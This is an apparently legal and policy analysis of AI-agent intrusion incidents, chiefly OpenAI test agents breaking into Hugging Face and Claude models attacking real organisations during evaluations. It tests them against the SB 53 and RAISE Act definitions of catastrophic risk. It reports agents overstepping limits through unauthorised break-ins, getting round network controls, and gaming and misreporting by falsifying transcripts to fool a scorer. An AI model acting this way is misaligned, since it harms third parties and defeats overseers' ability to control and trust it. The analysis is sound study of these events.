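Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI found the agents on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out, when they were attacking OpenAI's own systems. It linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team had found the "anomalous activity internally", which could give the mistaken impression that it had caught the break-in at Hugging Face.

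OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI reached this conclusion after studying the incident, and an attack is easier to recognise once it is known.

By 19 July, agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, a group of connected servers. Some of these agents ran on a second internal model and used material that earlier agents had left behind. That model came from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next planned release, but its later training was different. OpenAI's statement that no model planned for upcoming release was involved refers only to the exploitation of Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs after the alert of 19 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all use and training of the research model behind the intrusion.

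### What the agents were after

OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer is the program that decides whether an agent has passed.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they did not need to steal flags. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the flag. An agent with an impossible task could never pass such a check honestly, so the agents looked for a way to trick it. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show them how.

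In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the flag alone would have been enough. Breaking into another company's systems did not improve the agents' scores.

The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. The investigators had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. The agents found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 also showed an interest in solutions or in records of earlier attempts. When the agents had to pick a main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60 percent of the attackers and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail, but the labels do at least suggest that both motives were common.

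It also found 66 agents with a broader interest in obtaining credentials or infrastructure for the group to share, and 21 that aimed to help their peers. By then, some agents had strayed far from their assigned task. None of the listed motives was to damage Hugging Face or make money from it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

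### Whether the agents hid what they were doing

The agents falsified some of OpenAI's records. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found entries that misreported what the agent had run or what result it had got. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests of the technique, and the transcripts still showed the agents preparing them. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering was to fool the automated scorer rather than a person.

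Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's. Reasoning about hiding from people was rare and weak. The clearest examples were aimed at the victim, Hugging Face. One agent submitted a malicious change to the company's private code and described it as a temporary diagnostic.

These findings warrant caution. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They found that it sometimes sided with the attacking agent, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their evidence also stops at 13 July, before agents gained control of the OpenAI research cluster, which may have given them better means of altering records. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that a separate search for severe deception was still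 under way and had not found anything notable so far.

### What Hugging Face lost

OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging platform. They also modified a private code repository, but the change never reached the live service. Some of the private data they took ended up in public datasets on Hugging Face, and in at least one case it was encrypted.

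The effect on customers seems to have been small. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents reached customer content in only five datasets, all apparently linked to ExploitGym, judging by their names and files. What seems to be an earlier version, quoted on the link blog skybrian, more definitely described the contents as challenge solutions. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* confirms that an edit replaced the stronger wording, so it is safer to say that the agents accessed data related to the test than that they stole the answers. According to the earlier version, the agents also read some operational records tied to customers' search queries.

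Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and it verified that its published software was clean. It had to rebuild the compromised servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. Its July disclosure mentions no injuries or physical damage and does not give the cost of the work.

Other organisations were affected to a lesser degree. The agents used four accounts on four outside services. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. The relay was a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, that the agents had broken into. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

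OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, but it had to rebuild parts of its research systems and hold back training. It says this came at "significant cost" but gives no figure.

### Claude models that attacked the wrong organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had got into real organisations' systems, according to Good Morning America. Anthropic has not named the organisations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and dates the earliest incident to April.

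All three happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target to find hidden information. The testers had told the models to attack but had not chosen these victims. A misconfigured test environment run by another company let the models reach the internet, where they treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise.

This is an important difference from the Hugging Face case, where many agents wrote that the victim was outside their task and attacked it anyway. The distinction depends on Anthropic's interpretation of its own transcripts. Anthropic has not used the configuration mistake as an excuse, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

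Anthropic ran these tests without its usual filters and misuse monitoring, much as OpenAI had done. The models still had their ordinary safety training, unlike the versions sometimes used in testing that are trained only to be helpful.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It identified the three incidents on 24 July, notified the victims and its testing partner, Irregular, on 27 July, and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The earliest had gone unrecognised for about three months. According to The State of AI, the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either, and learned of them from Anthropic. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the intrusion into its systems within days.

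### Other incidents

Claude Mythos 5 was also involved in an incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The testers had switched off its cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access, so the incident involved neither an escape nor a misconfigured connection.

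Meta and Google have also had cases in tests run with Irregular. Separately, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal.

The table compares the intrusions at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims with the AISI incident.

| Incident | Task | What people knew, and when | Concealment from the developer | Evaluation? | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
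| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Attack practice programs using a specified weakness | OpenAI staff saw earlier warning signs from late May; Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Some false entries in transcripts, apparently aimed at the scorer; little sign of hiding from people | Yes, by the developer, with reduced safeguards | Private code, credentials and limited data taken; servers rebuilt; no cost given in the July disclosure |
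| Three unnamed organisations, from April 2026 | Find hidden information in capture-the-flag exercises | Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and notified the victims on 27 July; the two it reached had not noticed | Anthropic found the activity by reading the transcripts | Yes, in another company's misconfigured environment | Unauthorised access to real systems |
| AISI test, reported August 2026 | Cybersecurity test with internet access | AISI reported it on 4 August | Unclear | Yes, by a government institute | Unauthorised actions on the live internet |

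## Did the model act without human oversight or outside human control?

The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk lists three kinds of conduct. None of the intrusions described above involved help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, so only the other two kinds could fit. One covers a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The other covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

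No court appears to have interpreted either phrase, and neither Cal OES nor California's attorney general appears to have published a view. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines neither phrase. Any answer is therefore a prediction of what a court would do. California courts start with the ordinary meaning of a law's words in context. If the words could reasonably have more than one meaning, judges look at the law's purpose and drafting history, usually giving a committee's analysis more weight than one legislator's remarks. They also try to give every word some effect and to avoid absurd results.

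### What counts as a cyberattack

In ordinary English, a cyberattack is roughly a hostile attempt to break into, disrupt or damage someone else's computers. It is less clear whether spying counts. One definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary covers stealing controlled information as well as disabling or destroying systems. The Tallinn Manual, a study by legal scholars of how international law applies to computer operations, limits the term to operations likely to injure or kill people or to damage objects.

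Under the Tallinn definition, GTG-1002's espionage would not be a cyberattack. But a California court is unlikely to borrow a definition from the law of war for a statute about AI developers, especially when the statute's findings name hacking as a concern. Computer-crime law is a closer comparison. Section 502 of California's Penal Code and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act both punish people who deliberately get into systems without permission and copy data. Both laws treat conduct like GTG-1002's as a serious offence even if no system is damaged, though neither settles what "cyberattack" means in SB 53.

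Hostile purpose is harder to establish. The agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn how a test scorer worked, and the investigators found no intent to damage the company. The lack of such intent probably doesn't matter, because the agents knowingly entered another company's systems and took private code and credentials, which most people would call an attack whatever the reason.

The three intrusions in Anthropic's tests are less clearly cyberattacks. According to Anthropic, the models mistook real systems for targets in an exercise. The systems' owners had not consented, so the intrusions were not penetration tests. They qualify as cyberattacks if unauthorised entry is enough, but may not if a hostile state of mind is required. Unauthorised entry seems to be enough, because SB 53 lists "a cyberattack" separately from conduct that would be a crime if a human had committed it. A cyberattack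 therefore doesn't have to satisfy the mental element of any particular crime.

If a court chose a narrow meaning of "cyberattack", theft and extortion might still cover some cases. Theft in California normally requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property, which is hard to apply to copied data. However, section 499c of the Penal Code treats copying a trade secret as theft in some circumstances, and GTG-1002 had Claude look for proprietary information. Section 523 punishes a written threat sent with intent to extort as severely as extortion itself, even if the victim never pays, so it might cover GTG-2002, where nobody knows whether any victim paid. But the condition about human oversight applies to theft and extortion too, so neither crime would cover an attack that a person meaningfully supervised.

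### What the words about oversight require

"No oversight, intervention, or supervision" ordinarily means that all three are absent, so conduct falls outside the item if a person meaningfully provides any one of them. The three terms overlap, and SB 53 doesn't distinguish between them.

Giving the model a task can't alone count as human oversight. Somebody starts nearly every AI agent and tells it what to do, so if the initial instruction were enough, hardly any attack would qualify. The item can therefore cover an attack that a person ordered but did not supervise.

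Short summaries of the law leave out words that can change the answer. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, shortens the test to "no human oversight". Under that wording, one human click would take an attack outside the item. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* keeps "meaningful" but mentions only intervention, so a person who watched the whole attack without stepping in might not count. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* refers to an "autonomous cyberattack", which could lead readers to ask how much of the work the model did, although the test in SB 53 is what the people did.

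The drafting history helps explain why the item is so narrow. An early version of SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure separately from crimes that a model "autonomously engages" in, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. SB 53 began with a similar division. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, records one item covering a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about oversight, and another covering extortion, theft and other serious crimes committed "with limited human intervention".

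By 5 September, the drafters had moved cyberattacks into the item on crimes and replaced "limited human intervention" with the present wording. Courts often treat the removal of words from a bill as a sign that the legislature did not want their effect. Here that suggests it is no longer enough that a model assists a human attacker or that the human did little.

Nobody seems to have explained the change publicly. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions only "narrowing and refining various definitions". The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the full Assembly, repeats this wording. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the 11 September hearing, contains no question about the change.

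Some evidence supports a broader reading. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the hearing that he worried about models that "make it easier to shut down the banking system or the electric grid". A model that makes sabotage easier is presumably helping a person. But Wiener was answering a question about worst-case scenarios, not explaining the words about oversight.

The committee's September analysis also justifies the list of conduct by citing models' ability to operate with "minimal or no human prompting". "Minimal" would describe GTG-1002 well. But the committee had already written the same sentence in July, about the older, broader wording. The surrounding passage still refers to a "large developer" and to "damage to rights in money or property", neither of which was in the September definition. The committee seems to have only partly updated the text, so it is weak evidence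 of what the new words mean.

### Two arguments about GTG-1002

The argument that GTG-1002 falls outside the oversight item goes like this:

1. Conduct is outside the item if a person meaningfully oversaw it, intervened in it or supervised it.
2. Oversight is meaningful if the person knows roughly what the model is about to do and can stop it.
3. Before a break-in, GTG-1002's operators received Claude's findings, and Claude waited for their approval.
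4. So the operators meaningfully oversaw the break-ins, and the break-ins are outside the item.

The argument that humans oversaw the model is strong for the most important step, because Anthropic says the operators decided whether it would happen. The argument is weaker for what happened inside the victims' networks. Claude worked out on its own which stolen credentials opened which services. In Anthropic's database example, the operator reviewed nothing until the model had downloaded the results.

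Approving a task can cover its individual steps when the person approving it knows what the result will be, as when a homeowner tells a builder to knock down a wall. An operator who approved a break-in may not have known which databases Claude would find or what it would do with them, so the argument is harder to defend by saying that the approval covered what followed.

Much depends on how large a piece of conduct a court examines. If it took every action separately, almost any campaign run by agents would contain something that nobody supervised. If it took the campaign as a whole, one approval at the start might cover weeks of unsupervised work. SB 53 does offer a clue, because the harm has to arise from the incident involving the conduct. It makes sense to look at the conduct that causes the harm, and in an espionage campaign that is largely the taking of data. This helps the opposing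 argument:

1. "Meaningful" must exclude some oversight, or the legislature would have left the word out.
2. Review is meaningful only if the reviewer has enough time and understanding to check what the model reports.
3. The operators spent minutes reviewing hours of work by a model that sometimes invented its results.
4. So their oversight was not meaningful, and the campaign is inside the item.

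The first premise is right. The second sets a demanding standard, since an operator who understands very little about a software flaw can still know that saying yes means breaking into a bank. The third premise is true on Anthropic's figures, but a short review isn't necessarily careless. A manager who takes five minutes to approve a payment that staff spent a day preparing is still supervising it. The operators also had to check Claude's claims because some were false, although Anthropic doesn't explain when or how they did this.

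A count of how often the human operators refused approval would help most. Even a few refusals would show that their approval mattered, while hundreds of instant approvals would suggest it was a formality. Based on what Anthropic has published, the break-ins probably fall outside the oversight item, but whether the data collection does is much less clear.

### Minutes of review and the power to refuse

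The argument about short reviews relies on the timing examples in Anthropic's report. The human share below is the operator's time divided by the total time spent by the operator and the model.

| Stage | Model's time | Operator's time | Lowest human share | Highest human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8% (2 minutes of 242) | 14.3% (10 minutes of 70) |
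| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4% (5 minutes of 365) | 14.3% (20 minutes of 140) |

The lowest figure assumes that the shortest review followed the longest job, and the highest assumes that the longest review followed the shortest job. If longer jobs had longer reviews, the human share was about 3 to 5 percent. Anthropic's estimate of the human share is higher, at 10 to 20 percent of the effort, and the two examples may not be typical.

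Whichever figure is right, the human share of the time doesn't measure a person's power to decide. An operator who spent ten minutes reviewing four hours of preparation and then refused to go ahead would prevent the break-in, even though the human share was only 4 percent. Someone else could watch all four hours on a screen and have no way to stop the model.

A legal test based on time would also wrongly treat a faster attack as far better supervised. If a new model did the four-hour job in four minutes and the operator still took ten minutes to review it, the human share of the total time would rise from 4 percent to 71 percent, even though the operator did the same review.

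Counting decisions has a similar problem. Humans made four to six decisions, including whether to break in, but these come to well under one percent when counted against the model's thousands of requests.

Review time is still useful evidence. If an operator approved a long and complicated attack plan within three seconds, it would be fair to doubt that anyone had read it. Two to ten minutes is enough to read a summary and make a choice, but probably not to check the work behind it. SB 53 leaves open whether oversight must include that check to be meaningful.

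### Whose oversight counts

So far, the oversight in question has been the attacker's. SB 53 refers only to "human" oversight, and the plain reading of "human" includes a criminal, even though people who write about AI safety usually mean oversight that keeps a model from doing harm. Other parts of the law specify whose control they mean. The control item names the "frontier developer or user", and the reporting provision on deceptive models refers to the developer's controls and monitoring.

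However, the word "human" must be limited to people with some authority over the model. Hugging Face's staff intervened in July 2026 by shutting the agents out, but if a victim's defence counted as human intervention, an attack would fall outside the item whenever somebody stopped it.

A court could go further and count only the developer's oversight. SB 53 regulates developers, and its findings mention "both malicious uses and malfunctions". On this reading, GTG-1002 would probably fall within the oversight item, because Anthropic noticed the campaign only once it was under way and then spent ten days working out its extent. But developers don't supervise most criminal uses of their models, so this reading would bring back most of what the July draft covered and the September amendments removed. It also fits poorly with the words "if the conduct had been committed by a human", which suggest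 conduct that no human is committing.

Companies that offer models online routinely monitor them for misuse. If that monitoring counts as human oversight, the item would rarely apply to anything their customers did.

Counting the attacker's oversight is therefore the most natural reading, but it has an odd result. Two gangs might use the same model to attack the same electricity company and cause the same blackout. If an operator in one gang reads and approves every command, while the other gang starts the agent and leaves it unattended, only the second attack can meet the oversight item. This example isn't far-fetched, since Anthropic's 2026 report on misuse found that a human had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

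Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives a model "used to" orchestrate attacks on power grids or financial systems as an example of a catastrophic risk. The example fairly reflects what worries people, but it meets the oversight item only if nobody meaningfully oversees the attack.

A court probably wouldn't find the exclusion of closely supervised cyberattacks absurd enough to depart from the statute's wording. People who direct cyberattacks are already committing crimes, and a legislature can reasonably aim a transparency law at what is new about AI. The exclusion also doesn't reward attackers, who have no duties under SB 53 anyway. It matters more for developers, who could leave these attacks out of their assessments of catastrophic risk and still follow the definition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would close part of this gap by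 covering certain help with a "cyber weapon", regardless of human oversight.

### What it means to evade control

SB 53 leaves "user" undefined too, but the wording of the control item makes clear that the model has to do the evading.

Evading control is probably different from "loss of control", which appears separately in SB 53's list of reportable incidents, because courts presume that different words in one statute have different meanings. Online summaries, including *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, sometimes treat the two as the same. A model can evade control for a few days before its access is cut off, whereas a developer that has lost control may be unable to get it back. The statute refers elsewhere to "deceptive techniques" and to "circumventing oversight mechanisms", so evasion probably doesn't have to involve lying.

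The committee's September analysis gives examples of loss of control that don't bind a court but help tell the disclosed cases apart. The first is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and drove in circles collecting points because this scored more than finishing the race. The analysis then moves "beyond malfunctions" to models that showed some ability to evade human oversight. GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment so that a person would help it past a test designed to block bots. Another model, facing replacement, copied its code to where the new version was supposed to go. Others, losing at chess, tried to hack the opposing program. These models tried to get past an obstacle or a rule, whereas the boat program followed a badly chosen goal without getting round any restriction.

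GTG-1002's operators, not Claude, evaded Anthropic's safeguards. They lied to Claude about who they were, and it then did what they wanted.

Breaking the developer's rules is not enough to count as evading control. The best argument to the contrary is that the item protects the control of the developer *or* the user, and Claude was doing something its developer had forbidden. But nearly every criminal use of a model breaks the developer's rules, so almost every human-run cyberattack would then count as evasion, and the oversight condition in the neighbouring item would add very little. Courts try to avoid readings that make a condition nearly redundant. The other campaigns that Anthropic disclosed also fall outside the control item, because Anthropic describes no case in which the model escaped from the attackers using it.

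The Hugging Face intrusion is the clearest match for the control item. OpenAI was both the developer and the user. The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and on contact with each other, and many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. The case closely resembles that of the chess models, because an agent that couldn't pass its test by honest means looked for a way to beat the scorer.

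The agents seem to have evaded OpenAI's control in the ordinary sense of the word, because they deliberately got round the network restrictions OpenAI used to control them. One objection is that OpenAI never really lost control, because it could shut the agents down once it understood what was happening. But a prisoner who is recaptured after ten days has still evaded custody. A stronger objection is that evasion implies a wish to escape the people in charge. The outside investigators found little reasoning about hiding from humans, and most of the agents' efforts went into satisfying or fooling automated systems. Still, the ordinary meaning of "evading" doesn't seem to require a plan to escape from anybody.

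The intrusion also fits the oversight item. OpenAI staff started the test, but they weren't monitoring the agents' reasoning and didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended. Responders had dealt with trouble from the test agents in the weeks before, which was human intervention of a sort, but it had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Permission from one agent to another, such as the "GO" message, isn't human oversight.

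In Anthropic's three cases, the testers told the models to attack, and a configuration mistake in the test environment let them reach real systems. Anthropic says the models didn't break through a barrier to get there. The models resemble the boat program, which did what its developer had rewarded rather than what he wanted. The control item therefore probably doesn't cover these cases. That conclusion would change if the transcripts showed that a model realised a system was real and off limits but continued anyway.

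The oversight item fits the test cases better. People had ordered an attack, but Anthropic had switched off its usual misuse monitoring, and nobody noticed the earliest intrusion for about three months. If a mistaken break-in can count as a cyberattack, that intrusion was a cyberattack carried out without meaningful oversight.

In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the testers gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and it then took actions that they hadn't authorised. If "control" includes instructions, the model may have evaded it. There is no sign that it evaded control in the narrower sense of technical restrictions. The broader meaning would also include a model that deletes a file after its user has told it not to. The definition's harm element would keep such trivial cases out of a law on catastrophic risk, so they are not a strong reason to prefer the narrower meaning.

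### The conduct element in each case

In the table, an attacker's oversight counts as human oversight, and each model is treated as a frontier model, although this is uncertain in several cases. The table covers only conduct, so a "yes" doesn't mean there was a catastrophic risk.

| Case | Cyberattack or listed crime without meaningful oversight? | Evading control? |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Probably not for the break-ins, which people approved; disputed for the data collection | No; the model served its users |
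| GTG-2002 | Probably not; a person directed the operation, though how closely is unclear | No |
| GTG-20006 | No for the intrusions that people directed; arguable for the scheduled collection of files | No |
| GTG-50014 | Arguable for the theft in which agents did nearly all the work | No |
| GTG-10007 | Probably not; people were more directly involved in the intrusions | No |
| GTG-50020 | Probably yes for the automated system; probably not for the human-directed workflow | No |
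| GTG-50029 | Unclear; Anthropic describes no fixed approval points | No |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Probably yes |
| Anthropic's three test incidents | Probably yes, if a mistaken break-in is a cyberattack | Probably not |
| UK AI Security Institute test | Unclear | Depends on whether "control" includes instructions |
| Australian Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear |

Among the human-directed campaigns, GTG-50020 best matches the oversight item because its automated system apparently had no approval step before exploitation. Its builders chose the system's purpose, but unlike GTG-1002's operators, they did not decide whether exploitation should go ahead.

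The scheduled jobs in GTG-20006 look similar, but the item requires a frontier model to be "engaging in conduct". If Claude wrote an ordinary script that then collected the files by itself, the model may not have been engaging in conduct when the theft took place. GTG-10007's agents ran unattended, but they gathered material that anyone could open, which is neither a cyberattack nor theft.

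## Did the harm reach fifty casualties or a billion dollars?

None of the companies that disclosed these intrusions has reported a death or an injury, and none has published a total loss for any victim. On the public facts, no case reached either figure in the harm element. An intrusion could still have posed a catastrophic risk, since a risk can exist before any harm does. The lack of a published total also doesn't mean that victims lost nothing, so the rest of this section covers which losses would count and how large they would have had to be.

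### Deaths and injuries

Because the casualty and dollar thresholds are alternatives, an attack that injured 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither.

Neither state defines "serious injury". Both acts use "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury" elsewhere, and courts presume that different words mean different things, so someone could argue that severe psychological harm counts too. The argument is weak, because "the death of, or serious injury to" more than 50 people suggests physical harm. It would matter most for GTG-50029, the hacktivist whose search service exposed people's political affiliations, but Anthropic doesn't report that anyone suffered either kind of injury in that case.

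The extortion operation of summer 2025 came closest to endangering lives, since GTG-2002's victims included healthcare providers and emergency services. But the attacker copied their data and left their systems running. Attacks that lock hospital computers are more dangerous, though even these rarely approach 50 deaths each. The economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, so the full toll was probably higher, but it was spread over many separate attacks.

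### Whether copying data damages property

Both state acts count intangible property, but neither defines which intangible things are property. JD Supra's *Is your confidential information "property" if it does not qualify as a trade secret?* describes a similar question in a federal court in San Francisco, where a data storage company accused a competitor of illegally accessing its databases. The company argued that taking the information was wrongful even if it wasn't a trade secret. The court dismissed the claims based on that argument because information is property only if some existing law recognises it as property. On that approach, a technology company's secret designs would probably qualify, but a government's register of its citizens might not.

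Even if the data is property, copying it leaves the owner with everything they had before. The closest California precedent is the Court of Appeal's *Casillas v. Berkshire Hathaway Homestate Insurance Company* (2022). According to the complaint, investigators working for insurers hacked a document system almost daily for 15 months and copied about 33,000 litigation files. Two people whose files they copied sued for trespass to chattels, a tort that protects movable property. The court assumed the allegations were true but still rejected the claim, because the hacking had not damaged or disrupted the system or harmed the files. The law firm Severson notes in its summary that the plaintiffs could still use their files freely.

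*Casillas* fits espionage well, but the court decided only what one tort requires. It also left open whether the plaintiffs had a property interest in the files. They complained about privacy and confidentiality, whereas a company whose trade secret gets out loses something with a market value.

Trade secrets best support the claim that copying can cause a loss of property. Justia's *CACI No. 4402. "Trade Secret" Defined*, a standard California jury instruction, quotes an appeals court as saying that trade secret law protects "only the right to control the dissemination of information". A spy who copies a secret takes away some of that control, even though the owner still has the file.

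The US Supreme Court has reasoned similarly. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it wrote that the holder of a trade secret loses the property interest once others are allowed to use the data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), a reporter had leaked forthcoming newspaper columns to stock traders, and the court held that the newspaper had lost property because it no longer had exclusive use of the information. Neither case interpreted a state law like SB 53, but they make it hard to argue that copying can never cause a loss of property.

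The size of the loss is harder to determine. A stolen design keeps most of its commercial value if an intelligence service doesn't share it, because competitors still don't have it, but the owner may lose nearly all of that value if the service passes the design to a rival manufacturer.

California courts also expect proof of value. Proskauer's *Yield Dynamics, Inc. v. TEA Systems Corp* (2007) describes a dispute over eight segments of copied source code, which the owner lost because the segments had no independent value and it had not proved any damages. The same issue can defeat a criminal case. Oncidi's *People v. Laiwala* (2004) describes how an appeals court reversed a conviction for grand theft of a trade secret in a case about the information's economic value.

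In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court held that electronic records, like paper ones, can be the subject of conversion, the civil counterpart of theft. That helps to establish that data is property, although the man who sued had lost access to his records, whereas a victim of copying still has access. But in *E.J. Brooks v. Cambridge Security Seals* (2018), the court held that trade-secret damages must reflect what the owner lost, not the development costs the thief avoided. By analogy, the victims' loss would not be measured by what the data GTG-1002 took was worth to China.

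California lets the owner of a trade secret recover the thief's unjust gains, but those gains probably don't count under SB 53 either, because its dollar threshold measures damage to or loss of property.

Theft of a valuable trade secret can probably cause a loss of property under both acts, but copying ordinary records probably can't. Anthropic doesn't say what proprietary information GTG-1002 found, so outsiders can't value it.

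### Clean-up costs and share prices

A company that finds an intruder has to work out what happened, replace credentials, rebuild servers, tell its customers and often pay lawyers. Whether this spending counts as property loss could matter more than the value of the data.

The main California authority against counting it is the state Supreme Court's decision in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel staff, and Intel complained about lost productivity and the time its technicians spent trying to block him. The court held that these losses weren't an injury to Intel's computers, which had worked as intended.

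Hugging Face, by contrast, had to rebuild the servers that the agents had compromised. When an intruder changes a machine so that its owner can no longer trust it, the owner has a good argument that the machine is damaged, and the cost of repair is a normal way to measure damage. The argument is weaker for the cost of forensic specialists, and very weak for the business lost when customers leave.

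SB 53 has no language covering the cost of responding to an attack, which legislatures have included in other computer laws. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines "damage" as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, and separately defines "loss" more broadly to include response costs. Section 502 of California's Penal Code lets victims recover what they reasonably spent on checking whether an intruder had altered their systems.

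Its drafting history also weakly favours a narrow reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in July 2025 that the bill covered "damage to rights in money or property". By September the phrase was "damage to, or loss of, property". Dropping "money" suggests that spending money is not enough by itself.

If every payment counts as lost property, the word "property" excludes almost nothing and the threshold becomes a test of total cost, which the legislature could have written in fewer words. There is still a reasonable argument for counting every payment, since money is property and a company that pays investigators $10 million has lost that much of it. AGORA's copy of SB 53 also includes an instruction that courts should construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

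Ransom payments are easier to count as losses, because a victim who pays has plainly lost money to the attacker. If each of GTG-2002's 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 percent of the billion-dollar threshold. Some demands were higher, but the average payment would have had to exceed $58 million to reach the threshold.

The text of SB 53 does not require the damaged property to belong to someone other than the developer. OpenAI's own losses from the Hugging Face incident could therefore count, and they may be larger than Hugging Face's. Rebuilding parts of OpenAI's research systems looks like repairing damaged property. The delay to training looks more like lost time, and was partly a precaution OpenAI chose to take.

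*Section 1423 Loss of equity* (New York State Senate, 2026) excludes lost equity value, as California's law does, so it doesn't change the result. Both exclusions also affect the argument about copied data. Shares are intangible property, and a fall in their price doesn't destroy or take them. If "damage" and "loss" covered only destruction and taking, legislators would not have needed to exclude falling share prices. This suggests that other intangible property, such as a trade secret, can be damaged by losing value. However, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed California's exclusion among the concessions, so it may have been included only to reassure the bill's opponents.

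### What five average breaches would cost

An estimate for GTG-1002 gives a sense of how far the campaign probably was from the threshold. It needs several assumptions, all but the last of which make the threshold easier to reach:

- The group broke into five organisations. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful", so five is a guess.
- The whole campaign was a single incident.
- Everything a breach costs its victim counts as property loss.
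- Each breach cost about the average.

Five victims would have to lose more than $200 million each on average. IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million worldwide, and at $6 million when the attackers used AI. The figures come from the Ponemon Institute's study of 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, a period that includes the GTG-1002 campaign. The average for American victims was about $11.5 million, according to Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026).

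The table multiplies these averages by the number of victims. The rows for 17, 30 and 200 victims use figures from Anthropic's reports. The row for 30 unrealistically counts every organisation GTG-1002 targeted as one it broke into.

| Assumed victims | At $4.99 million each | At $6 million each | At $11.5 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (GTG-1002, assumed successes) | $25 million | $30 million | $58 million |
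| 17 (GTG-2002, organisations potentially affected) | $85 million | $102 million | $196 million |
| 30 (GTG-1002, all targets) | $150 million | $180 million | $345 million |
| 200 (GTG-50014, customers of one software provider) | $998 million | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion |

Five average breaches would cost between 2.5 percent of the billion-dollar threshold, using the worldwide average, and 6 percent, using the American one. GTG-1002 would have passed the threshold only if its average victim had lost about 40 times the worldwide average, or 17 times the American one.

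Average breach costs are a poor guide to what a state-sponsored spy might take from a major technology company, and one very valuable secret could change the result. IBM's category of AI-enabled breaches also consists mostly of deepfake impersonation and malware, not agents running a campaign. However, the averages include a good deal that may not be property loss. *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026) lists the cost of detecting and escalating a breach, and business lost through disruption and departing customers. If courts left those out, the totals would fall further.

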